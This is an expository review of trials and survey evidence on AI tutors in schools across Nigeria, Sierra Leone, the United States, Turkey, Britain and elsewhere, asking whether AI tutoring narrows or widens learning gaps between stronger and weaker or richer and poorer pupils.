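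When two Sierra Leonean pupils started one SD apart in maths, the stronger one finished, on average, about 0.19 SD ahead in ordinary classes and about 0.38 SD ahead in Gemini classes. Gemini therefore roughly doubled the advantage that went with a strong start. Both figures are far below one SD partly because a single test measures pupils with error, so high and low scorers tend to score closer to the average on the next one.

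In Nigeria, attendance explains very little of the extra gain among stronger pupils. Pupils who scored one SD higher on earlier exams attended about a third of a session more, which is worth about 0.01 SD, but their extra gain was 0.15 SD. So stronger pupils gained more mostly because they learned more from each session. This result would count against the levelling theory that weak pupils gain most from equal hours.

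### Family background, girls and reading

Nigerian pupils from better-off homes also gained more. De Simone and colleagues built an index from parents' education, a place to study, and whether the home had a computer, a phone and an internet connection. Judging by the reported standard errors, one SD on the index is about 1.4 points, so a pupil one SD above average gained about 0.47 SD and a pupil one SD below gained about 0.14 SD. They mention anecdotal evidence that the programme was often one of poorer pupils' first experiences with a computer. These gains are in the total score, which includes questions on digital skills and AI, so the difference in English alone could be smaller. Google and Fab AI report no results by family background, so the only evidence on it here comes from the Nigerian trial, whose participants were volunteers.

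Neither the Nigerian nor the Sierra Leonean trial is good evidence that AI tutors help girls more than boys. Girls gained more in Nigeria, where the table shows a slight loss for boys. But boys made up only about a fifth of the tested pupils, and De Simone and colleagues warn that the difference seems to come from a girls-only school that had been doing worse than the others. In Sierra Leone, the girls' extra gain of 0.08 SD is within the margin of error. If real, it would be welcome, because girls there finished about 0.3 SD behind boys with the same starting score.

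More surprisingly, pupils with low scores on an English reading test gained about as much in maths as those with higher scores. The knowledge gap hypothesis of Tichenor and colleagues implies that poor readers should gain least from a tutor that works in writing. Teachers in Sierra Leone would also expect this, since 11 of them brought up pupils' difficulties with reading and writing in four focus groups of four or five teachers each. Some pupils copied questions wrongly from the blackboard, and others gave up on Gemini's long replies. Two teachers asked for spoken output.

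Pairing may account for this. Nine teachers said they had deliberately paired a strong pupil with a weak one so that one could read for both. Alternatively, the test may not have separated pupils well, since most read very poorly. If pairing is the reason, a weak reader alone with a phone would do worse than these pupils did.

### Why weak pupils gained more from other software

Strong and weak pupils in Rajasthan gained about equally from Mindspark, and phone calls from human tutors helped children of the least educated caregivers most. Adam and Lester describe two more programs for young children, both of them adaptive software rather than AI tutors. Chimple, a learning game in India, raised first-graders' maths scores by 0.35 SD in a randomized trial, and the weakest gained most. In Kenya, a 2026 trial of a program by the company EIDU covered 1,955 children in 291 government pre-primary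 schools and found an effect of 0.53 SD, with most of the gain in the first part of the trial. Researchers doing related work warned that fast learners could end up using the shared devices more.

The difference may come from the level of the lessons. Mindspark tests each pupil and, if necessary, goes back several grades. In Nigeria, every session covered a topic from the current year's syllabus. In Sierra Leone, the training showed teachers how to include the pupils' grade in the prompt, and the class was supposed to stay on one topic. One teacher described telling pupils to retype the topic when Gemini changed the subject. Another said some pupils did not know their times tables. A chatbot can go back to easier material, but a prompt that asks for eighth-grade algebra makes that less likely.

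This explanation fits the Rajasthan experiment in which exercises at pupils' own level helped the weakest quarter of each class. No trial has yet tested it with an AI tutor. A trial could give some classes grade-level prompts and others a short test that sets each pupil's starting point. As with Mindspark, the second design might not raise official exam scores.

Google and Fab AI accept that their programme widened the gap and say they want to narrow it. They doubt that more capable models will fix the problem and suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers matter more, though their finding on reading gives little support to that part of the explanation.

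### Wider gaps in class, narrower gaps between countries

The programmes in Nigeria and Sierra Leone widened gaps within classes, but similar programmes could narrow the gap between countries. In PISA science, Rwanda scores 165 points below the average OECD country. If pupils in a poor country gained 0.25 SD on average, or roughly 16 to 26 PISA points, they would close 10 to 16% of a gap that size. This assumes that a whole school system would see the same effect as a closely supported trial, that the gain would last, and that richer countries would not get a similar gain from the same software.

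Even then, the rise in the average would come mostly from pupils in the upper half of the class. The share of pupils below a minimum level might hardly change, because the weakest pupils gained least. In the Nigerian trial, weaker pupils still made a useful gain while falling further behind, as poorer pupils in the Philippines did between the last two PISA rounds. In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils well below average gained almost nothing, so the programme would not help them even if it were judged only by their own progress.

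The trials also took place in schools that could run the programme. The Nigerian team chose schools with computer labs. In Sierra Leone, EducAid stationed a monitor at each of the 12 schools to charge the devices and fix connection problems, and nine teachers still named the internet or the power supply as an obstacle. Neither trial included rural schools with neither internet nor power. If a ministry started with the schools that are ready, the national average could rise while the gap between connected and unconnected schools grew.

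## Trials of AI tutors in richer countries

The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone lasted six and eight weeks, too short to show whether pupils keep using an AI tutor once it is no longer new. A trial in Tennessee ran for two school years, and its researchers had records of the messages pupils sent to the tutor in the second year. Other trials in Turkey, Britain and the United States were shorter, but some compared different kinds of help, such as a chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints, or an AI tutor and a human one.

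### Two years of Khanmigo

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils there who are behind in maths attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. A lottery in each school assigned remedial pupils in one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy. The software chose exercises to match their latest test scores, and they could open Khanmigo with a click when they got stuck. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but does not supply answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without a chatbot.

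The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD a year on a test the district gives to all its pupils. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for any effect is only moderately strong, because the main estimate, which uses scores from every term, is statistically significant by one method and narrowly misses significance by another.

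Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a larger figure, the second-year treatment-on-the-treated effect of 0.14 SD. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing 0.084 by 0.61, because assigned pupils spent only 61% of their terms in the remedial sessions. Many had caught up enough by then to leave. The true effect is smaller if pupils who left kept some benefit.

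Pupils in Tennessee were scheduled for more than two hours of sessions a week, but cancellations, testing and absences cut practice to about half an hour a week, or roughly 11 hours in the second year. Each hour of practice added about 0.007 SD, less than half the 0.016 SD in Sierra Leone. The tests probably explain part of that difference, because half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered material from the lessons, while Tennessee used a general maths test. At Tennessee's rate, 30 hours would add about 0.2 SD instead of the 0.45 SD that a rate of 0.015 SD per hour implies.

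Khan Academy seems to produce similar gains without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low cite a non-randomized study that estimated the benefit of an hour's practice at 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it best. Within the Tennessee programme, pupils who mastered more skills each week improved more, but among pupils who mastered the same number, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better. These are correlations, and no group used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off, so we can't tell from the trial how much the tutor added.

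The second-year results are also weak evidence that gains shrink with longer use. Compared with pupils who never had the programme, those who got it for the first time in the second year gained 0.22 SD that year, and those who had it for both years gained 0.09 SD. The comparison included only about 1,000 pupils, all of whom were still behind after a year, so Oreopoulos and Low treat it as exploratory. If the difference is real, it is another reason to distrust projections that multiply the gain from a few weeks by the length of a school year.

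Only pupils who were behind received the programme, so it narrowed one gap almost by design. They were about two-thirds of an SD below their grade average, and a gain of 0.08 SD closes about an eighth of that gap. If the district gave everyone the same software, some or all of the narrowing could disappear, as Ceci and Papierno warned.

Among the remedial pupils, Oreopoulos and Low found no difference in gains by starting score, race or eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals. But the trial could have missed a difference of up to about 0.05 SD a term between poorer and better-off pupils, when the average gain was only 0.04 SD a term. The estimate for starting scores is even less certain, and stronger pupils could have had as large an advantage, relative to the average gain, as they did in Sierra Leone.

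### What pupils wrote to the tutor

In the second year, 96% of the pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which the pupil made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. When pupils did write after a mistake, half of the conversations had three messages from the pupil or fewer. Oreopoulos and Low sorted all the messages by type, and their examples, mostly paraphrased to protect pupils' privacy, give a sense of each:

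| What pupils sent | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with little or no explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Questions about the maths, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal replies and requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Messages unrelated to the maths | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

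The largest category is hard to interpret because a pupil who types "6 x 8" may be doing the minimum or may just be answering the question Khanmigo asked.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no change in how often pupils wrote to it. They still think that better design could raise engagement, for instance through speech or a tutor that remembers the pupil. After the trial, Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to be active throughout practice. Khan told Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, that the results highlighted "how much motivation matters".

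Pupils used a reading tutor even less when Carly Robinson of Stanford and her colleagues studied it in two unnamed American school districts with many poor families. According to LA School Report, pupils were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that use never came close to the level needed to test whether the tutor works. Oreopoulos and Low add that when human tutors encouraged the pupils, use went up but scores did not.

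Use was high in Sierra Leone's teacher-led classes, where lessons consisted of working with the chatbot. In Tennessee, lessons consisted of exercises that pupils could finish without asking for help. Calculations based on access, uptake and hours had suggested that timetabling sessions was the best way to reach poorer pupils, but this ensured only that pupils practised, not that they received tutoring.

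A maths tutor called Goblins may have got pupils to do more work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes its rollout to 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and the tutor seemed to reach children who were learning English and children with disabilities. Pupils who solved that many scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Pupils were not assigned to the tutor at random, so the difference may come from keener pupils using it more. Only 6% of pupils spent half an hour a week on it.

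### When the answers come too easily

Khanmigo withholds answers because its designers feared that pupils would otherwise let it do their work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether that fear was justified, in a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial included nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes and covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum in four 90-minute sessions.

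In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some had only their notes and textbook. Some also had a plain chatbot, built on GPT-4, that worked much like ChatGPT. Others had a version of the chatbot that gave hints without the full answer. Its instructions included the correct solution and the mistakes that teachers expected pupils to make.

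| Average score, out of 100 | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The chatbot rows add the estimated effects to the average for classes without AI.)

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice and then 17% worse in the exam, a loss of about 0.2 SD. The hint-giving version removed nearly all of the harm but produced no gain, and the estimate is precise enough to make a gain above about 0.08 SD unlikely. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the plain chatbot helped pupils learn. Pupils misjudged the effects too. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the hint-giving version believed it had improved their exam results.

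Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The most common message pupils sent was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes might also have done harm, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. But faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no clear effect on the matching exam question. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so they should mislead pupils less, but they are also better at giving pupils finished answers.

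Both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores during practice, because weaker pupils gained the most. In the exam, the spread was no narrower than in classes without a chatbot. This is direct evidence that AI can narrow the gap in pupils' work without narrowing the gap in what they know.

Two studies suggest that the problem goes beyond one school. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a laboratory-style experiment in which 349 people had an AI assistant for fraction problems and 318 did not. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more readily. To check that this was not caused by suddenly losing an on-screen panel, the researchers gave the comparison group a panel of worked solutions and removed that too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026)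 uses records from a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and finds that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study covers millions of interactions but did not randomly assign students to use AI.

Two experiments with university students had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use ChatGPT or any similar tool. This half scored 0.28 SD higher on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a gain of 0.23 SD among 334 students preparing for an exam. Students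 who could use the AI tutor throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own.

These results may differ from Turkey's because of whether the AI did what the exam later tested. The Turkish exam tested problem-solving, and the plain chatbot had solved the problems for students. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, and their students used ChatGPT mostly to explain ideas, which left them more time to read. Students who had ChatGPT write the essay lost their advantage a week later, which fits this explanation. However, they made up only 9% of the AI users, or about seven people, and they had chosen to use it that way.

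Age and motivation may also matter. The university students were either paid for good results or preparing for an exam, and they could read an explanation and judge whether they had understood it. The remedial pupils in Tennessee, who rarely asked questions even when they were stuck, are more like the children an AI tutor would have to help to narrow skill gaps.

### Building the tutor into a course

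Hints that withhold the answer can prevent harm, but the Turkish trial provides no evidence that they are enough to produce learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor within a stricter routine. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County used a maths practice program with or without AI help. The researchers also randomly assigned some pupils to a mastery version, in which the goal is three correct answers in a row. Unlike the Khanmigo trial, this design compares the same software with and without AI.

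Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they got more of them right. After a mistake, they needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer. All pupils took a test without help a week later, and the mastery version alone did not improve scores. Pupils who had both the AI and the mastery version did somewhat better on the exercises they had practised, though chance could plausibly explain the gain. This modest result suggests that an AI tutor can add something to practice software when pupils have to work through their mistakes.

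Universities have run larger trials over whole terms, and two of them had conflicting results. The University of Maryland wanted to test an AI assistant it had developed for its courses before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. In autumn 2025, 15 of 30 instructors received the assistant by lottery, and the other 15 taught the same courses without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2,379 undergraduates in these classes. According to Barshay, the assistant lowered students' engagement and grades.

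*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a gain instead. The trial included 7,200 students in applied science, technology and maths courses from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors designed their own AI tools with technical help from the researchers, and a lottery decided whether each class got them at once or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 SD with classes weighted equally (plausible range 0.02 to 0.51) and by 0.32 SD with students weighted equally. Engagement and satisfaction did not change.

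Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students, but their trial did not test this, because it compared instructor-designed tools with ordinary teaching rather than with a standard tool. The explanation is plausible, and it would explain why a university's centrally provided standard tool did worse. The gain also does not measure the effect of AI tutoring alone, because only some of the tools were tutors that asked questions. Others produced practice exams, played a client in a business exercise or helped students find course materials.

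Both university results are less certain than their student numbers suggest. An instructor affects a whole class, and Maryland had only 30 of them. Li and colleagues compared exam results from 44 classes during the experiment with results from earlier terms. The Maryland students without the assistant could presumably still use ChatGPT at home. If so, the trial compared a particular assistant with whatever students were already using, and its result is weaker evidence about the value of AI than about that product.

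### Keeping a person in the conversation

An AI tutor can also work under a human tutor, who can correct it and notice when a child has had enough. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi, reports a trial of this arrangement on Eedi in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's AI trained for teaching.

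When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform showed a prepared hint, opened a chat with a human tutor, or opened a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor approved or rewrote each one before sending it. Pupils did not have to ask for help, which avoids the problem Khanmigo ran into. Oreopoulos and Low note that the platform presented the tutor as human in every chat, and pupils may write more willingly to a person than to a program.

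| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Prepared hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The next-topic result matters more because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The safer conclusion is that the supervised AI did about as well as a human tutor, at least on a single question soon after the chat.

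The supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with a change of one or two characters, and a review of all 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. When the supervisors stepped in, they most often changed the pace. LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain themselves after they had found the answer and wanted to move on, and some lost interest. Those pupils would probably have given up on an unsupervised tutor that did the same. Human supervision limits how cheap the tutoring can be, but most of the tutors said the drafts made it easier to help several pupils at once.

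Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger follow-up trial, with 1,525 pupils in 10 British schools over 12 weeks and results due in summer 2026. According to the trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), pupils will take a standardized maths test before and after, which will be a much better measure than performance on the next question on the platform. One group gets prepared material, one gets human tutors, and two get supervised AI, which in one of those groups also has access to the pupil's past work and mistakes. No group gets the AI without a supervisor, so the trial will not show how well it teaches alone.

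Tutor CoPilot gives the AI a smaller role, suggesting replies that a human tutor can use or ignore during an online session. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* summarises a trial that ran from March to May 2024 in nine schools that receive federal money for poor pupils. A lottery gave the tool to 388 of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 children in grades 3 to 6. All the children were below grade level, and two-thirds came from poor families.

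At the end of a session, 66% of pupils whose tutors had the tool passed a short test on the lesson, compared with 62% of the others. The gain was 9 percentage points for pupils of lower-rated tutors, from 56% to 65%, and 7 points for pupils of less experienced ones. Lower-rated tutors with the tool got about the same results as higher-rated tutors without it. The pattern is the same as among novice customer-support agents, but here the benefit went to the tutors' pupils.

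This is some of the best evidence in these trials for levelling. Poorer children often get less experienced teachers, so a tool that improves weak teaching most should help them most. But the gap that narrowed was between pupils with better tutors and pupils with worse ones. J-PAL does not report whether, among pupils with the same tutor, the weakest gained more than the strongest. The trial was not designed to measure scores on the state's yearly tests, so the lasting effect may be smaller than a test at the end of a lesson suggests.

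### Poorer pupils in English science classes

Medly, an AI tutor for the GCSE exams that English pupils take at about 16, had one of the larger measured effects in a rich country. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in biology, chemistry and physics with pupils in Years 9 and 10. For about 30 minutes a week over four weeks, pupils revised a topic they had already studied, using either Medly or other materials of their choice. Those who used Medly finished 0.33 SD ahead.

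A gain of 0.33 SD from two hours of revision is about 0.16 SD an hour, more than 20 times the rate in Tennessee. Much of that difference must come from the test, which had five exam-style questions on the topic pupils had just revised. Medly drills pupils in writing such answers and marks them by the exam boards' criteria. Teachers also checked the marks for their own classes and could change them. 31% of the pupils did not take the final test, more of them in the comparison group than in the Medly group. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary.

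The researchers also looked at pupils who qualify for the Pupil Premium, extra government funding for disadvantaged children in English schools. These pupils gained 0.28 SD and the others 0.35 SD, but the estimate for the disadvantaged group ranges from a slight loss to 0.59 SD. The trial is therefore consistent with a tutor that narrows the gap, widens it or has no effect on it. Like the Khanmigo trial, it found no clear difference between richer and poorer pupils but was too small to detect a moderate one.

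Reviews of the wider research suggest that this is typical. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (March 2026), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues searched more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Pupils usually did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it. Tools designed to guide pupils looked more promising than general chatbots. None of the studies of pupils took place in an American school.

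Stanford SCALE, the research group behind that review, updated it in November 2026, raising the count to 52 papers, including five new studies of pupils in American schools. The update covers papers published up to June, before the Khanmigo results came out, and the group still advises against generalising from the findings to American schools as a whole. In the March review, Fesler and colleagues described the effect of AI on educational equity as "largely unexamined". They thought AI could narrow gaps if it gave struggling pupils good individual help or improved the work of inexperienced teachers, provided that poorer districts could pay for tools designed for teaching.

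## Surveys and usage data on who learns with AI

In the trials, someone arranged access to the AI tutor and usually the sessions as well. Most children who use AI don't have that help, and use a chatbot as they like on whatever phone or laptop is available. Surveys and usage records describe these children better than trials do. These sources are good evidence of who uses AI, weaker evidence of what they use it for, and poor evidence of how much they learn.

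### Connections, devices and power

According to ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet this year and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Other gaps are smaller. Worldwide, 82% of city dwellers are online, compared with 63% of rural people, and 79% of men are online, compared with 74% of women. Among people aged 15 to 24, 86% are online, a higher share than among older people.

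Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile signal. Networks of 3G or better cover 97% of the world's population, so about a fifth of humanity has coverage and does not use it. Price is one reason. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country but 6.1% in the median "least developed country", a UN category for the poorest states. Someone there on half the average income would pay more than 12%, and ITU finds wide gaps of this sort between average earners and the poorest 40% within countries. Most families in poor countries cannot afford fixed broadband, which ITU (2025) estimated to cost more than a quarter of average income in a low-income country.

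Text tutors such as Rori use little mobile data. Speech would help weak readers most, but it uses more data, which raises the cost of reaching them.

The child also needs a device. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. Most households have one, but it often belongs to a parent, who may be out with it when the child has homework. Since phone owners outnumber internet users, many families could take a call from a tutor but not use a chatbot. Phone lessons like those Angrist and colleagues tested can therefore reach children an online AI tutor would miss, though an AI tutor that made ordinary phone calls could reach them too.

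Schools could make up for what homes lack, and scheduling the tutor in school reversed the gap in the access × uptake × hours calculation. But many schools in poor countries cannot offer tutoring this way. The United Nations' *Quality education* reports that more than a fifth of the world's primary schools have no electricity and fewer than half have computers or internet access. In the least developed countries, more than half have no electricity, and about three-quarters have neither computers nor internet access. A school programme would also miss the 273 million children and young people who are not in school.

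The share of primary schools with electricity has risen by about 10 percentage points worldwide since 2015, and by more than 30 points in Central and Southern Asia, where it now exceeds 80%, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). A country where half of primary schools lack electricity would need about 45 years to connect the rest at the worldwide pace, and about 15 at the pace of Central and Southern Asia. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that software could spread much faster than the electricity it depends on.

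In richer countries, the shortage of school computers is mostly over. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA 2025 results, reports nine school computers for every ten pupils in the average member country, up from six in 2012. Pupils whose head teachers say that a lack of digital resources holds back teaching score 13 points lower in science, or 2 points lower after adjusting for family background. Having more computers per pupil is not associated with higher scores, which is consistent with the Peruvian laptop trials.

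A connected child still needs a tutor that works in a language she understands. Models learn from written text, and far more of it exists in English than in most African languages, so a model that explains well in English may not do so in Hausa or Krio. The West African trials provide little evidence on this, because pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone worked in English, and many in Sierra Leone read English poorly. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most by adapting cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs. For tutoring, that would mean testing the model in each language before a ministry buys it.

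### AI use in rich and poor countries

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, and its September 2026 report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The worldwide share was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, one percentage point more than in the first. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 28.8% for the Global North (roughly the richer countries) and 16.2% for the Global South, and says the gap is growing.

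The share varies widely among rich countries. It is 64.3% in Singapore, close to 50% in Ireland, France and Norway, 33% in the United States and 24.7% in Japan. In Thailand it is 13.4%, according to a September 2026 report by RYT9, a Thai news site. The two reports give different figures for the leader, the United Arab Emirates, with 70.1% in one and 73.3% in the other.

These figures leave out most of what researchers need to study learning gaps. They exclude children under 15 and do not separate learning from other uses, so a person who asked for a recipe counts the same as one who practises algebra every evening. An average for the whole Global South also hides the difference between a middle-income city and a village without power.

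Adult usage rates are a poor guide to how teenagers use AI. Japanese adults are nearly twice as likely as Thai adults to use AI, but among 15-year-olds the order reverses. In the OECD's PISA survey, more than 40% of Thai pupils said they used AI to draft written assignments at least once a week, while almost 40% of Japanese pupils said they never or almost never used it for schoolwork. This may be partly because the two sources measure different things and PISA covers only teenagers who are still in school. But a country's schools, and what they ask pupils to write, probably matter as much as its income.

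The Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The figure was 26% in 2024, when Pew asked only about ChatGPT, so some of the rise comes from counting more products.

None of these sources covers differences between the sexes in much depth. Women are 94% as likely as men to be online, so if access were the only obstacle, the gap in AI use would be small. Use may differ for other reasons, such as confidence or the subjects girls and boys choose, but the OECD's discussion of chatbots compares pupils by family background, not by sex.

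### What pupils told the OECD

PISA 2025 offers the most detailed picture of teenagers, because the pupils who took the test also answered questions about their lives. The OECD asked how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT for four kinds of schoolwork. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* sets Scotland's answers beside the OECD average:

| Used a chatbot at least once or twice a week | OECD average | Scotland |
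|---|---|---|
| To help me learn | 45.5% | 29.8% |
| To do first research on a new topic | 31.2% | 16.1% |
| To summarise a text I had to read | 29.7% | 15.5% |
| To draft a written assignment | 28.8% | 12.5% |
| Never or almost never, for any of these | 14.0% | 32.0% |

The often-quoted figure that 46% of pupils learn with AI every week comes from the top row. It is the average for OECD countries, not for all 91 countries and economies in PISA, and it doesn't measure what kind of help pupils got. A pupil who asked a chatbot to test her on photosynthesis and one who asked for the answers to a worksheet could both report learning with AI. The figure also doesn't measure how long pupils spent using it. In Tennessee, nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil didn't use it on most practice days.

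Pupils' use of AI varies more between countries than Scotland's lower figures suggest. In *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), more than 40% of pupils draft assignments with AI at least weekly in ten systems: Viet Nam (the highest, at 52%), Macao, Thailand, the Philippines, parts of Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Singapore, Mongolia and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these are middle-income countries with low scores. Across all systems, those with heavier use tend to have lower average science scores, although use accounts for only 16% of the differences in scores between systems. Among high-scoring systems, pupils in Korea and Singapore use AI a lot, while those in Japan and Estonia use it little.

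Among 15-year-olds who are in school and have internet access, pupils in poorer countries have taken up chatbots at least as eagerly as those in richer ones. In free online courses, by contrast, enrolment and completion rose with a country's wealth. The pattern within countries is closer to that of the online courses. The OECD found that pupils who never use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones. It suggests that a lack of devices, stable connections or paid versions may hold poorer pupils back.

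Self-reports like these call for some caution. Pupils in Rwanda said they spent 3.2 hours a day learning on digital devices at school, as much as pupils in Denmark and Iceland, and another 2.9 hours at school on devices for leisure. Together that would fill almost the whole school day. The more likely explanation is that many misunderstood the question, though PISA's Rwandan sample represents only a third of the age group, and those pupils may attend unusually well-equipped schools. Schleicher also warns readers to be especially careful with the questionnaire answers from Albania and the United States. All of the answers date from 2025, before the models that pupils use now.

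### Do pupils who use AI score lower?

In the OECD's most widely reported finding, pupils who never or almost never use AI to draft assignments scored 509 in science, while those who use it for drafting every day or almost every day scored 481, after adjustment for family background. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* converts the 28-point gap into about a year and a half of teaching. The rule that 20 points equal a year of teaching gives 1.4 years, though that estimate is subject to the rule's weaknesses.

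Moderate users do about as well as non-users only in one of the four kinds of schoolwork:

| Purpose | Science scores after adjustment for family background |
|---|---|
| To help me learn | Weekly users score about the same as pupils who never use AI; daily users and those who use it twice a month or less score lower |
| Summaries and first research | Pupils who never use AI score highest; moderate users beat both rare and daily users |
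| Drafting | Pupils who never use AI score highest; moderate users lead rare and daily users by less |

(The Star has weekly users ahead of everyone in the first row. The OECD calls them similar to non-users, which is the safer description.)

In Fortune's *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) interprets the results as showing that AI "has led to" lower skills and scores. The OECD does not claim this, and Hong also quotes its warning that the differences may reflect who uses AI and how. PISA tests each pupil only once, so its data can't show whether pupils fell behind after they started using chatbots or started using them because they were already behind. Schleicher himself suggests that struggling pupils may rely on AI more.

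Adjusting for family background does not solve this, because background accounts for only about 12% of the variation in science scores, and two children of engineers can be at opposite ends of the class. If anything, the adjustment probably makes non-users look better, since frequent users tend to come from richer homes and so would be expected to score higher.

Pupils who use AI to summarise a text only once or twice a year score lower in science than both those who never do it and those who do it every week. Such rare use can hardly have harmed their learning, so their lower scores are the best clue that the pupils differed to begin with. The same hidden differences could also affect the daily users' scores, alongside any real harm from AI.

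Some selection effects should favour frequent users, though. Pupils who use AI daily report more curiosity than others, whatever they use it for, and weekly users report the strongest motivation to learn. Daily users are therefore not simply pupils who have given up, and their lower scores despite this curiosity are a reason to take the possibility of harm seriously.

The headline is also misleading about who is being compared. The 509 is for pupils who never use AI for drafting, but many of them use it for something else. In Scotland, 62% of pupils never or almost never draft with AI, but only 32% avoid it for all four purposes. The 28-point gap therefore partly reflects different kinds of AI use, such as asking a chatbot to explain osmosis rather than to write a history essay.

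The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. On PISA's original scale, 28 points is 0.28 SD. In the Turkish trial, a chatbot that gave pupils answers lowered their scores by about 0.2 SD on an exam that closely followed the problems they had just practised. It would be odd if help with writing assignments lowered scores by more than that on a broad science test, which is much less closely related to the work pupils had help with. Years of daily use could have a larger effect than the trial's four sessions, but pupils had had chatbots for less than three years when they sat PISA.

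Some harm still seems likely among pupils who have AI do their work for them. The Star mentions a study of 27,000 Chinese students, published in June, in which AI reduced homework time and raised homework marks but led to significantly worse exam results. Results in Turkey showed the same split between assisted and unassisted work, in a far smaller group.

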